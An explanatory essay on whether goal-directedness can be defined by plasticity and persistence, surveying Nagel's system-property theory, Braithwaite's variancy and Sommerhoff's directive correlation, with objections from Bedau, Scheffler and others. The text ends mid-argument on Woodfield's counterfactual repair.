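# Can Goal Pursuit Be Analysed by What a System Would Do? Plasticity, Persistence and Their Counterexamples

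## What does it mean for a system to persist toward a goal?

A falcon chasing a pigeon turns when the pigeon turns. A heat-seeking missile does much the same behind an aircraft, and a human body keeps its core temperature close to 37°C in both cold and hot weather. People describe all three by naming an outcome, such as catching the pigeon or staying at 37°C. Philosophers call such systems goal-directed. A system, or a stretch of its behaviour, is goal-directed when it is aimed at some outcome, whether or not it reaches that outcome, so a falcon's chase is still goal-directed if the pigeon escapes.

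The three have little else in common. The falcon has a brain and perhaps something like a desire for food. The missile has a heat sensor and steering fins. The body's heat control works even during sleep, and it maintains a condition of the body itself, whereas the falcon and the missile pursue something outside themselves. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) asks what makes it appropriate to talk of goals in such different cases. He examines an answer that a group of scientists and philosophers developed in the mid-twentieth century. They held that the systems share a pattern of behaviour, in which each reaches its outcome from many starting points and corrects itself when pushed off course. Ernest Nagel, the American philosopher of science who stated the view most carefully, called it the system-property theory.

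### Plasticity and persistence

Plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. For example, a hungry falcon placed anywhere in a grassy field will head for whatever prey is near. Persistence is compensating for disturbances in ways that keep the system on course for the outcome. A disturbance is a change that would prevent the outcome if the system did not respond. For example, an icy wind would lower the body's core temperature below 37°C if the body did not respond, but shivering replaces the lost heat.

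*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj 2023) illustrates both plasticity and persistence with a rat that has a good nose and enters a maze with food at the centre. The rat's behaviour is plastic because it finds the food from any entrance that connects to the centre. It is also persistent, because the rat looks for another passage if someone blocks the one it was about to take, and climbs over a hurdle if someone puts one in the way.

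A system can be plastic without being persistent. Kodaj's example is a marble in a round bowl, which ends up at the bottom when released from any point on the rim. If the bowl has barriers fixed to the inside, like the rat's maze, the marble gets stuck on its way down because it can't go round them.

Bedau, by contrast, counts the marble as persistent in *Goal-directed systems and the good* because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, and he then uses the example to argue against the whole approach. The disagreement is partly about which disturbance to consider, since gravity brings the marble back after a push but doesn't get it past a barrier. A system may cope with one kind of disturbance and fail with another, so persistence is always relative to some range of disturbances, as Tugby's definition allows.

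*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) avoids the dispute with an animal example, in which a snake strikes at a frog. The strike is so fast that a signal from the eye would probably not reach the muscles in time to alter it. A snake can hit frogs at various distances and angles, so it shows plasticity. But if the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the snake cannot follow it, so the snake shows no persistence during the strike.

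### Judging what would have happened

On any one hunt, a falcon starts from one place and the pigeon takes one path. When we call the falcon's behaviour plastic or persistent, we are usually making a claim about hunts that did not happen. For example, if the falcon had started from the other side of the field, it would still have reached the pigeon. This is a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would have followed if something that did not happen had happened. A *plasticity conditional* is a counterfactual claim that the system would still have reached the outcome if it had started elsewhere or met a given obstacle.

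A conditional about something that never happened needs more than a false "if" part to be true. Otherwise, "if the pigeon had turned left, the falcon would have landed and gone to sleep" would be true whenever the pigeon turned right. Most philosophers use a method that goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed versions of it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On this method, the conditional is true if the "then" part holds in the nearest situations where the "if" part holds, meaning those that otherwise differ as little as possible from what really happened.

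For the falcon, this means imagining that the pigeon turned left while keeping nearly everything else the same, including the falcon, its hunger, the wind and the laws of nature. If the falcon swings left and catches the pigeon in all such situations, the conditional "if the pigeon had turned left, the falcon would have caught it" is true. Unless a hunter really was about to fire, situations in which a hunter also shot the falcon do not count against the conditional, because they depart further from the facts than necessary.

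Unlike the conditionals of elementary logic, counterfactuals judged in this way can go from true to false when a condition is added to the "if" part. "If the pigeon had turned left, the falcon would have caught it" may be true, while "if the pigeon had turned left and a gust had thrown the falcon into a tree, the falcon would have caught it" is false, because the longer "if" part picks out different situations. This helps anyone who wants to explain goals by conditionals. We can always describe some obstacle that would defeat a system, but that alone does not make every plasticity conditional about the system false.

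A less welcome consequence is that the surroundings help to settle which situations are nearest. If a net hangs just to the left of the pigeon's actual path, the falcon would have flown into it if the pigeon had turned left. The conditional about turning left is then false, however good a hunter the falcon is.

### Dispositions, and the moment at which a system has them

Conditionals of this kind are familiar from simpler cases. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile. Perhaps no one will ever strike it, but it would probably break if someone did. Fragility, solubility and elasticity are dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain conditions.

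The glass breaks when struck roughly because of the way its molecules bond. The physical or psychological property that produces the response is called the causal base of the disposition. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the base includes a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms and so switches off the heating. In a cat waiting at a mousehole, it would include the state of the cat's muscles and, presumably, its interest in mice. Two things can share a disposition but have different bases. A falcon and a missile both tend to turn after a turning target, but the falcon does it with eyes and nerves and the missile with a sensor and a circuit. Dispositions are therefore an obvious place to look for what the two have in common.

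Dispositions also bear on a puzzle about time. Philosophers call a fact synchronic when it holds at one moment, such as the falcon being thirty metres above the field at noon, and diachronic when it holds over a stretch of time, such as the falcon having circled since half past eleven. A system shows persistence over a stretch of time, as it is disturbed, corrects itself and returns to course. Yet for system-property theorists, as Tugby explains, goal-directedness is a "here-and-now" property, one that a system has because of how its parts are organised at present.

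This separates system-property theorists from philosophers of biology who define goals by their history. On a common evolutionary account, the goal of a heart is to beat because earlier hearts spread through the population by beating. System-property theorists accept that natural selection explains how hearts and falcons came to have their organisation, but they deny that having a goal consists in that history. On their view, if an exact duplicate of a falcon came together by accident, it could be hunting within hours, despite having no evolutionary history.

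The glass suggests how an object can have a property at a given moment even when that property concerns events that take time. Breaking is a process, but the glass can be fragile at noon without going through it. Similarly, a missile could be disposed at noon to correct its course, though its target has not yet swerved. It is much less clear whether pursuing a goal is like being fragile in this respect.

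### Where the theory came from, and why a purpose-free definition appealed

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 essay on the striking snake to an attempt by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. With Arturo Rosenblueth, they proposed to study any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, leaving its inner structure aside. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because there is no final condition toward which its movement tends.

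Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were most interested in negative feedback. In this mechanism, signals from the target indicate how far off the object is, and this error controls what the object does next, limiting any movement that would carry it past the goal. They used "teleological", the traditional term for whatever involves ends or goals, only for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way.

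In *The Directiveness of Organic Activities* (1945), the marine biologist E. S. Russell took the marks of goal-directed activity to be persistence in the face of difficulties and the use of alternative means to the same end. His description still contained the words "goal" and "end". An abridged chapter of the book is available as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). R. B. Braithwaite's presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Teleological Explanation* (1947), supplied the notion of plasticity that Kodaj and others still use. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defined adaptation in terms of what would happen in other circumstances, and Braithwaite developed his own account in a 1953 book.

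Nagel took up the approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in his 1977 Dewey Lectures, which he reprinted in a 1979 collection. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, notes that the name "system-property view" dates from this later discussion. By then the biologist Ernst Mayr had proposed a rival view, which tied goal-directedness to control by a program, with the information in DNA as the leading example. Nagel replied that such control is not sufficient for goal-directedness, and gave the knee-jerk reflex as a counterexample because it lacks persistence.

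These writers wanted a reduction. To reduce one kind of fact to another is to show that facts of the first kind consist in nothing more than facts of the second. For example, once we specify how energetically the molecules of a gas are moving, there is no further fact about its temperature. A reduction does not eliminate what it reduces, so gases still have temperatures. Tugby reports in *Teleology* (2024) that Nagel thought biologists fully entitled to speak of goals. For Nagel, an explanation that cites a goal differs from its mechanical equivalent mainly in emphasis, since the first focuses on the end of a process and the second on the conditions that produced it.

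Such a reduction appealed in the 1940s largely because teleology had a poor reputation. Early modern philosophers had attacked the idea that things in nature happen for the sake of ends, and Hobbes mocked people who wrote as though stones fell because they desired to be lower down. Teleology also seemed to imply that later events cause earlier ones. If the falcon turns at noon because of a capture at five past, the cause seems to come after its effect, and the capture may never occur. Rosenblueth and colleagues blamed teleology's decline chiefly on this implication, and regretted that scientists had rejected the notion of purpose along with backward causation.

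A definition based only on plastic and persistent behaviour avoids both difficulties. Everything that makes the falcon turn at noon happens before noon, and the missile can have a goal without having desires. Bedau grants these advantages, though he thinks the approach fails. The definition also makes claims about goals testable, at least in favourable cases, because an experimenter can put a system in new situations and see whether it still heads for the same outcome.

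The reduction works only if the definition does not rely on purposes. The theorists therefore could not say that a missile has whatever goal its designer intended, because an intention is itself a state aimed at an outcome, and the explanation would be circular. It is also doubtful that a system's goal is always the one its designer intended. Tugby cites an example from a later paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a weapon turns out to be organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's wishes.

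A falcon may be disposed at every moment of a chase to correct its course, but it is still a fair question whether dispositions a system has at each moment add up to pursuit over time. A system might also reach the same outcome repeatedly through luck, or because something outside it keeps correcting it, and anyone who defines goals by patterns of behaviour has to say what is missing in such cases. Before Newton, educated people counted falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel mentioned these examples in 1961 when he left open whether the distinction between systems with goals and systems without them always has an objective basis. If it does, those people were mistaken about the smoke, and the question is whether observers today can be mistaken in the same way about what a system is trying to do, or about whether it is trying to do anything.

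## How do plasticity and persistence define a goal?

Plasticity and persistence are rough notions until someone specifies which starting points and disturbances count, and what a system must do about them. Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel each tried to do this. Braithwaite's definition concerns the range of circumstances in which a system succeeds, Sommerhoff's the fit between a system's response and its surroundings, and Nagel's the changes inside a system that compensate for one another.

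### The three definitions

Braithwaite, who had introduced plasticity in *Teleological Explanation*, spelled it out in terms of causal chains. Let *b* be a system, such as a falcon, and let *e* be its state at the start, including its position and its hunger. Let *f* be the field conditions, meaning everything outside the falcon that affects what happens next, such as the wind and the pigeon's position. Together *e* and *f* determine a causal chain *c*, a series of events in which each leads to the next. Finally, let Γ be a type of event, here catching the pigeon. Now keep *b*, *e* and Γ fixed, and collect every *f* for which the chain ends in Γ. Braithwaite called this collection the variancy, φ:

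φ = { *f* : the chain that starts from *e* under *f* ends in Γ }

The falcon's behaviour is plastic if φ has more than one member. Braithwaite also used the variancy to explain how people predict what animals will do without knowing how they work. If φ contains all of ψ, the set of circumstances likely to arise, the falcon will catch the pigeon in any of those circumstances. Someone who has watched many hunts may have good reason to believe this while knowing nothing about falcons' nerves.

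The variancy leaves out how the system succeeds. Sommerhoff's notion of directive correlation puts this in, by comparing what the system does with what its surroundings are doing. Something happens at time *t*₀, which we can call *C*. For example, a dog barks on the pigeon's right. By a later time *t*₁, *C* has had two effects, a state of the environment *E* (the pigeon veers left) and a response by the system *R* (the falcon veers left). At *t*₂ an outcome *G*, the catch, may follow. Sommerhoff called *C* the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common", because it is a common cause of *E* and *R*. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to *G*, if three conditions hold:

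- *C* could have taken other values within some range, and each would have produced a different *E* and a different *R*.
- Every *E*, together with the *R* that *C* would have produced alongside it, leads to *G*.
- Mismatched pairs of *E* and *R* do not lead to *G*.

If the dog had barked on the other side, both birds would have veered right, and the falcon would still have caught the pigeon. The falcon would have missed if it had gone left while the pigeon went right. The condition about mismatched pairs excludes cases in which the response makes no difference to the outcome. For example, if a man waves his arms to make the sun rise, it would have risen even if he had kept them still. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked on set-theoretic versions of the definition in his journal in 1958 and 1959, under entries he indexed as *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*.

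Nagel's definition, which Tugby sets out in detail, describes a system *S* in terms of its parts. *E* is now the system's whole environment, and *G* is the goal state. *A*, *B* and *C* are parts of *S* whose states affect whether *S* is in *G*. Nagel wrote these states as *A*ₓ, *B*ᵧ and *C*_z, where each subscript can vary. The state of the whole system at a moment is the combination (*A*ₓ *B*ᵧ *C*_z).

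Suppose *S* is in *G* at *t*₀. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take *S* out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. *S* is directively organised toward *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change in a way that leaves *S* in *G*, or at least heading there, at some later time *t*₁. To cover outside disturbances, Nagel could add a variable *F*_w for the state of the environment.

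One of Nagel's biological examples, which Bedau also discusses, is the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water. Drinking a lot would raise the concentration of water well above that level if nothing else changed. But the kidneys begin to remove water faster and the muscles release less of it, so the concentration returns to about 90%. Nagel also required the goal state to be distinctive of the system, so not every state that a system returns to counts as a goal.

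### A heater with and without a thermostat

A simple example is a room whose temperature is always the outside temperature *w* plus the heat *h* that a heater adds. The heater can add anything from 0 to 15 degrees, and the target temperature is 19 to 21°C. In one version, a thermostat controls the heater and brings the room as close to 20°C as it can. In the other, the heater is jammed and always adds 10 degrees.

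| Outside (°C) | Thermostat adds | Room | Jammed heater adds | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 26 |
| 21 | 0 | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| 22 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 32 |

The thermostat can keep the room on target whenever some *h* between 0 and 15 puts *w* + *h* between 19 and 21. This is possible in weather from 4°C, with the heater at full power, to 21°C, with the heater off. With the jammed heater, the room is on target only when *w* + 10 is between 19 and 21, which limits the range to 9 to 11°C.

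In Braithwaite's terms, the thermostat's variancy runs from 4 to 21°C and the jammed heater's from 9 to 11°C. In Sommerhoff's terms, a cold front is the coenetic variable. It lowers the temperature outside and, by cooling the room, causes the thermostat to turn up the heat. Adding 15 degrees suits an outside temperature of 5°C and adding 4 degrees suits 16°C, but swapping them would put the room at 9 or 31°C. Because the target is a band, small mismatches do no harm. At 12°C outside, the heater can add anything from 7 to 9 degrees. In Nagel's terms, when it is 10°C outside and the heater is adding 10 degrees, a drop to 5°C outside is a primary variation, because the room would fall to 15°C if the heater did not change. The thermostat compensates by adding 15 degrees instead.

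The two definitions give different results for the jammed heater. Its variancy has many members, including 9.5 and 10.5°C, so it is slightly plastic according to Braithwaite. But it is not directively organised at all according to Nagel, because it compensates for nothing. A drop from 10 to 9.5°C does not take the room out of the target band, so it isn't a primary variation, and the heater can't keep the room in the band after any change large enough to be one. Nagel's result seems better, because the room stays on target only when the weather happens to suit the heater.

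The example also shows why these writers thought goal-directedness comes in degrees. Any minimum number of disturbances that a system must overcome would be arbitrary. Tugby finds the same answer in Braithwaite, in Nagel and in Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 paper: a system can be more or less plastic and persistent. Nagel compared systems by how inclusive their range of primary variations is. If we add a cooler that can remove 5 degrees, the thermostat will cope with everything from 4 to 26°C, which includes its whole previous range. Comparison is harder when neither range includes the other, as with a heater that works from −10 to 5°C, because we then need some way to measure the ranges.

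A system can succeed often even if its range is narrow. In a cave where the surrounding air is always 10°C, the jammed heater keeps its room at the target temperature every day of the year, just as the thermostat would. They differ only in what would happen if the air grew colder or warmer.

### The ball in the bowl and the pendulum

The marble in the bowl seems to meet Nagel's definition, because when a push takes it out of *G*, the forces on it change and bring it back. A pendulum set swinging by a gust of wind also settles back to its lowest point. Few people would say that either has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, because many systems settle back into some state of balance, and nearly all of them appear to be plastic and persistent. Nagel agreed that this was a problem, because he thought a definition that applied to almost every process would no longer distinguish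 anything.

Bedau has three objections to the proposal that such a system has a goal only when people take an interest in the state it returns to. It implies that nothing had goals before there were people. There are surely animals that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals that interest no human. And being fascinated by a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

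### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's own solution was to add the condition that the variables controlling a goal-directed system must be independent (he said "orthogonal"). Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

Nagel illustrated it with the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed while the arms hang at any angle, because no law of nature connects the two. Likewise, the laws of physics allow the heater to be off when it is 5°C outside, as would happen if someone cut the wire.

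A pendulum, by contrast, fails the condition. When its bob hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back toward the lowest point with a force of *mg* sin θ, where *m* is the bob's mass and *g* is the strength of gravity. The displacement fixes the restoring force, so no other combination of the two is physically possible. The marble fails the condition for the same reason.

This has a strange result, which Nagel accepted. If scientists began to count the link between engine speed and governor arms as a law of nature, the engine would no longer be goal-directed, though nothing about it had changed. Suppes explains that Nagel meant independence relative to the *known* laws, and regarded this as an honest admission about the state of science. But then whether a system has a goal depends partly on what physicists know. Nagel could have avoided this by appealing to the actual laws,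 known or not, but he would then have needed a way to distinguish laws of nature from regularities that hold only because someone built a certain machine.

Bedau's main criticism is that the condition fails on every reading. If a system needs only two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band qualifies, since temperature affects the band's length and the local temperature can't be deduced from gravity. Most real pendulums qualify for similar reasons. If instead the forces that restore the goal state must be independent of each other, the blood system qualifies because its kidneys and muscles are separate, but so does a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination would exclude the pendulum with the magnet, but it would also exclude the blood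 system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the response would exclude every pendulum, but it would also exclude working thermostats, which make the heating depend on the cold. Nagel eventually required only that the two be independent apart from any connection the system itself creates. The engine's governor meets this condition, since the connection disappears when we unhitch the governor. Bedau replies that the marble in the bowl meets it too. If we shatter the bowl, nothing returns the marble when we push it, so that connection also depended on how the parts were arranged.

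A defender of Nagel could answer that the unhitched governor and the engine are still two working parts, and each can take any of its usual values whatever the other does. A shattered bowl, by contrast, no longer supplies any restoring force, so nothing is left to vary independently of the marble's position. This fits a remark by the philosopher Justin Garson, which Tugby reports, that a ball is the same all the way through while typical goal-directed systems have distinct parts with distinct contributions. The answer seems right about these two examples, but it relies on a notion of separate working parts that would itself need a definition.

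Making a system more complex does not make it goal-directed. Bedau describes a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of its motion are complicated and indirect, but it is still only a pendulum. It has no part that registers where the bob is and adjusts the magnet accordingly. If we added one, it would be much less odd to say that the device was trying to keep the bob in the middle.

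### The feedback condition

Other writers do require a goal-directed system to contain a negative feedback mechanism, as the thermostat does. The room's temperature affects a sensor, the sensor controls the heater, and the heater changes the room's temperature. Frederick Adams (1979) and Roger Faber (1986) developed this proposal, which goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Tugby regards the feedback requirement as a companion to the independence condition, since it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are tied together by a law of nature.

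It matters that the sensor is a separate part, because we can describe a pendulum so that it seems to contain a loop. The position of the bob determines a force, and the force changes the position. If that were enough for feedback, the pendulum would again count as having a goal.

Requiring feedback may also exclude too much. A heater with its thermometer on the *outside* wall could add whatever amount of heat would bring the room closest to 20°C. It would cope with the same weather as the ordinary thermostat, from 4 to 21°C, and satisfy Sommerhoff's definition just as well. But it has no feedback loop, because the room's temperature doesn't affect it. If twenty guests warm the room by 3 degrees, the ordinary thermostat turns the heat down, while the other heater's output stays the same and the room reaches 23°C. Feedback therefore lets a system deal with disturbances it can't detect separately.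 That is a good reason for engineers to use it, but less clearly a reason to say that the heater with the outside thermometer has no goal. Rosenblueth and his colleagues themselves counted a snake's strike as purposeful, although the snake gets no feedback during it.

### Accepting the marble, or setting a harder test

Tugby wonders why the theory needs extra conditions. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the theory's defenders could say that the marble has a little of it and a homing missile has a lot. The marble returns to its place only within the bowl, and it won't climb back in if someone puts it on the table. Tugby supports this reply with recent work on degrees of goal-directedness by the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock. Rosenblueth and Wiener apparently accepted that such simple things can be goal-directed, since they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted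 roulette wheel as examples.

This at least partly answers Nagel's worry that the concept would no longer distinguish anything, since everyone has some height and we still find it useful to talk about height. But it isn't obvious that the marble's degree of goal-directedness is low. In a bowl the size of a stadium, a marble would return to the bottom from thousands of places, while our thermostat works over a span of 17 degrees. Yet making the bowl bigger does not seem to bring the marble any closer to having a goal. Bedau's pendulum examples suggest the same about adding complexity, and he concludes that having a goal differs in kind from merely behaving as if one had a goal.

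Kodaj keeps the theory simple in another way. He defines *x*'s goal as reaching state *G* if and only if *x* has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach *G*. He needs no further condition about parts or feedback because he thinks the marble, which cannot get round barriers as the rat can, is not persistent to begin with. Living things far less intelligent than a rat can pass this kind of test. Russell quotes the physiologist Charles Sherrington's description of a cut nerve fibre growing back toward a wasted muscle. The fibre may take many days to get through an obstruction, and it stops growing once it has connected with the muscle.

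But barriers also stop systems that do have goals. A heat-seeking missile will fly into a cliff that stands between it and an aircraft. If this doesn't show that the missile lacks a goal, Kodaj has to explain why being stopped by barriers in a bowl shows that the marble lacks one, and why the marble's recovery from pushes is such weak evidence that it has one. He could say that the missile gets round some obstacles, such as a swerve by its target, while the marble gets round none. But then he can't count a push as an obstacle, and his definition gives no reason to exclude it.

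His treatment of gravity is more convincing. Suppose that the Sun has a disposition to attract the Earth. It would attract the Earth from any position, and nothing we put in the way would stop it, so this disposition looks perfectly plastic and persistent. Kodaj replies that nothing *can* obstruct gravity. The claim that the Sun would overcome every obstruction is true only in the empty sense in which all unicorns love jazz. He therefore requires the disposition to be plastic and persistent non-vacuously, which means that there must be possible obstacles for the system to overcome. Electric forces face real obstacles and do not go round them, so they do not count as goal-directed either. (Kodaj's example of an obstacle is a nonconducting material. A metal cage would be a better one, since it shields whatever is inside from electric fields outside.)

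Kodaj also answers an objection from Andrew Woodfield's 1976 book on teleology that we can make any behaviour look plastic by describing its starting points finely enough. A defective rat might find the food from only one starting point. If we count a position that differs by a single molecule as another starting point, the rat succeeds from two, and we can reach thousands in the same way. Kodaj answers that we should describe the starting points and the outcome at the same level of detail. If we ignore single molecules when we describe the rat as reaching the food, we should also ignore them when we count its starting points.

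Israel Scheffler (1959) raised another objection. If the rat always defecates after feeding, its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to both outcomes, though presumably it entered the maze only for the food. Kodaj replies that an experimenter could prevent the by-product and see whether the rat still got to the food. The experiment distinguishes the goal from the by-product only if the rat wouldn't find another way to bring about the by-product, but that is a safe assumption for most by-products.

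### Does the marble lack a benefit?

Bedau thinks all these repairs miss the reason the marble lacks a goal, which is that its return to the bottom does no good to anyone or anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs, by contrast, is good for the woodpecker. He imagines an animal whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movement now benefits the animal, and Bedau says the organ is at least part of a goal-directed system. If he is right, studying the motion alone could not settle whether there is a goal.

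The example is less decisive than it looks, because having a function is different from having a goal. Tugby points out that a coat peg has a function when people use it in pursuing their goals, but it is too simple to pursue anything itself. We could likewise say that the marble in the balance organ serves the animal's goal without having one of its own. Bedau anticipates part of this reply and points out that being inside a larger system, such as a solar system, is not enough to give a marble and bowl a goal. But a defender of Nagel would say that the larger system has to be goal-directed, which the animal is and the solar system isn't.

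Some goals also benefit nobody. Kodaj, discussing a related account by Bedau of why organs do what they do, gives the example of a man who sets out, for no reason, to count the blades of grass in his garden. Barandiaran and Rama make a milder proposal in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They treat goals as temporary attractors, states toward which behaviour tends for a while, and connect them to what an organism needs to maintain itself. A marble has an attractor at the bottom of its bowl but does nothing to maintain itself, so it would have no goal on this view. A missile would seem to have none either, but Nagel wanted a definition that covered both missiles and falcons.

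### Goals without plasticity or persistence

The objection so far has been that plasticity and persistence are not enough for a goal. Some critics say that a system can also have a goal without them, and Tugby cites two examples, Woodfield's cuttlefish and Douglas Ehring's (1984) lottery.

A cuttlefish seizes a prawn by shooting out two tentacles, and like the snake it strikes too fast to correct its aim on the way. The strike is surely aimed at the prawn, yet it isn't persistent. The system-property theorist can fairly reply that we should consider the whole hunt. Before it strikes, the cuttlefish turns to face the prawn and adjusts its distance, and it adjusts again if the prawn moves.

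Lotteries are harder to deal with. Suppose a woman buys one ticket, number 4071, in order to win. She wins only if the machine draws 4071, and once sales have closed she can do nothing to make up for an unlucky number. Her variancy contains only one draw, unless we use Woodfield's trick to divide it up, counting 4071 on a rainy day separately from 4071 on a dry one. She may have been very persistent before the draw. She would have gone to another shop if the first had been shut, and borrowed the money if she had lost her purse. But this was persistence in getting a ticket, which she wanted only as a means to the prize. If we identify her goal with the outcome she would have reached in spite of obstacles, we get the wrong answer. To get the right one, the theorist would apparently have to mention what she wanted and what she believed about lotteries, and Nagel's definition was supposed to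 do without either.

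## What is the goal when the system fails to reach it?

A woman with a lottery ticket is trying to win, even though she will almost certainly lose. Falcons often miss the pigeons they chase, and a cat may wait all afternoon at a mousehole and catch nothing. A theory of goals has to cover pursuits like these, which is hard to do with plasticity and persistence because both notions concern systems that reach their goals.

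### Pursuits that never succeed

Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that fails because of the feedback that should guide it. It is designed to hit a moving light and steers by the light's direction and intensity. If it swings too far to one side, it receives a stronger signal to turn back and swings too far to the other. The swings grow, and the machine misses. They called this undamped feedback and saw something similar in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

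Very little may separate a machine of this kind from a successful one. Suppose that the light stands still, that the machine is *d* metres to one side of it, and that at each step the machine moves back by *g* times that distance. Its next distance *d′* is then

*d′* = (1 − *g*) × *d*

where a change of sign means that it has crossed to the other side. If *g* is 1.9, a machine that starts 10 metres off goes to 9 metres on the other side, then to 8.1 metres on the first side, and eventually settles on the light. If *g* is 2.1, the distances are 11, 12.1 and 13.3 metres, and the machine never gets there. The two machines could be identical apart from the setting of one dial. It would be strange to say that one is trying to reach the light and that the other isn't trying to do anything.

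If having a goal depends on a record of success, a system that never succeeds seems to have no goal. Richard Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) began a published exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Tugby reports that Taylor raised the problem of unreached goals in a second paper that year. Scheffler took it up in 1959 and 1963, and Ehring in 1984. Scheffler complained that a theory like Braithwaite's allows us to ascribe a goal only if we have already seen similar behaviour succeed. His example is a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door. The dog is surely trying to get out, even if nobody ever opens the door. Lowell Nissen (1997) called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories.

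A defender might reply that one failure needn't count for much if similar systems succeed. Other dogs have got out of places by pawing at doors, and most falcons catch something eventually. This doesn't help with the overshooting machine if every machine of that model has the same setting. It also implies that the first dog ever to paw at a door was not trying to get out, since no dog had yet succeeded. Finally, it conflicts with the claim that goal-directedness is a here-and-now property, because whether this dog has a goal would depend on what happened to other dogs.

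Rosenblueth and colleagues could name the goal in their examples of failure because they already knew it. The designers had built the machine to hit the light, and someone had asked the patient to pick up the glass. A definition that does not appeal to purposes cannot rely on this kind of knowledge.

### Looking for what isn't there

Sometimes a search fails because its object does not exist. In the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet that some of them believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. Vulcan does not exist, so no search from any observatory could have found it. Tugby describes a similar case, in which scientists search in vain for a chemical element, and he doubts that their behaviour can be plastic when there are no routes to the goal.

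The difficulty is greater for accounts of goal pursuit that require feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a system needs signals from the goal at some time if it is to attain it, but Vulcan did not exist and so could send none. Taylor suggested describing negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as a process in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. A heat-seeking missile that chases a decoy flare has feedback in this sense, although none of it comes from the aircraft. But because this description mentions no outcome, we cannot use it to tell which outcome the missile is pursuing.

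Other goals are impossible. Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means using only a compass and a straightedge to construct a square equal in area to a given circle. Mathematicians have known since 1882 that nobody can do this. Hobbes would have failed from any starting point and by any method, but squaring the circle was certainly his goal.

### The cat and the cream

Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could simply stop requiring the behaviour to reach its goal. This creates another problem, which he illustrated with a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole. We can state it with Braithwaite's variancy, the set of circumstances in which the behaviour would end in a given outcome. Let *e* be the cat's present state, including its crouch. There is one variancy for catching a mouse and another for drinking cream:

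φ(mouse) = { *f* : the chain that starts from *e* under *f* ends with the cat catching a mouse }

φ(cream) = { *f* : the chain that starts from *e* under *f* ends with the cat drinking cream }

The actual circumstances, with no mouse and no cream, belong to neither set. If having a goal requires the behaviour to succeed, the cat has neither goal. But if it only requires that success be *possible*, the cat has both, because each set has many members. A mouse could come out quickly or slowly, and someone could put the cream by the door or under the table. We could add a third set for birds and a fourth for sardines. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

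A cat seeking a mouse and a cat mewing at the refrigerator both want food, but we would normally say that they are trying to do different things. This is a reason to doubt that the cat's goal is just to get food, with mice and cream as different ways to reach it, though that may be true of some hungry cats.

Tugby argues that Scheffler's example raises a worse problem for system-property theorists than our being unable to tell which goal the cat has. In their view, having a goal is just a matter of showing a certain pattern of behaviour. If the pattern fits mice and cream equally well, there is no further fact for observers to miss, so nothing makes it true that the cat is after a mouse. Ignorance alone would not threaten the theory, since there can be a fact that nobody knows, such as how many pigeons were in London at noon on 1 January 1900.

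Tugby's own example is his baby son, who has sometimes cried at night while his parents slept. Tugby thinks there should be a definite answer to whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle. One could doubt this about a young baby, whose distress may not yet be aimed at anything so specific. It is harder to doubt it about the cat, which has chosen a spot where mice come out and cream never does. If the theorist says that the matter is settled when a mouse appears and the cat pounces, then the cat's goal at noon would depend on what came out of the hole five minutes later.

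### Letting conditionals fix the goal

Woodfield did not hold the theory himself, but in 1976 he considered a repair on its behalf. Roughly, the goal of a piece of behaviour is the outcome it would have ended in if there had been no obstacles. If something essential is missing, that counts as an obstacle too. So the dog's obstacle is the closed door, and the cat's is the lack of a mouse. Tugby writes out the conditional for the cat, and a similar one works for the dog:

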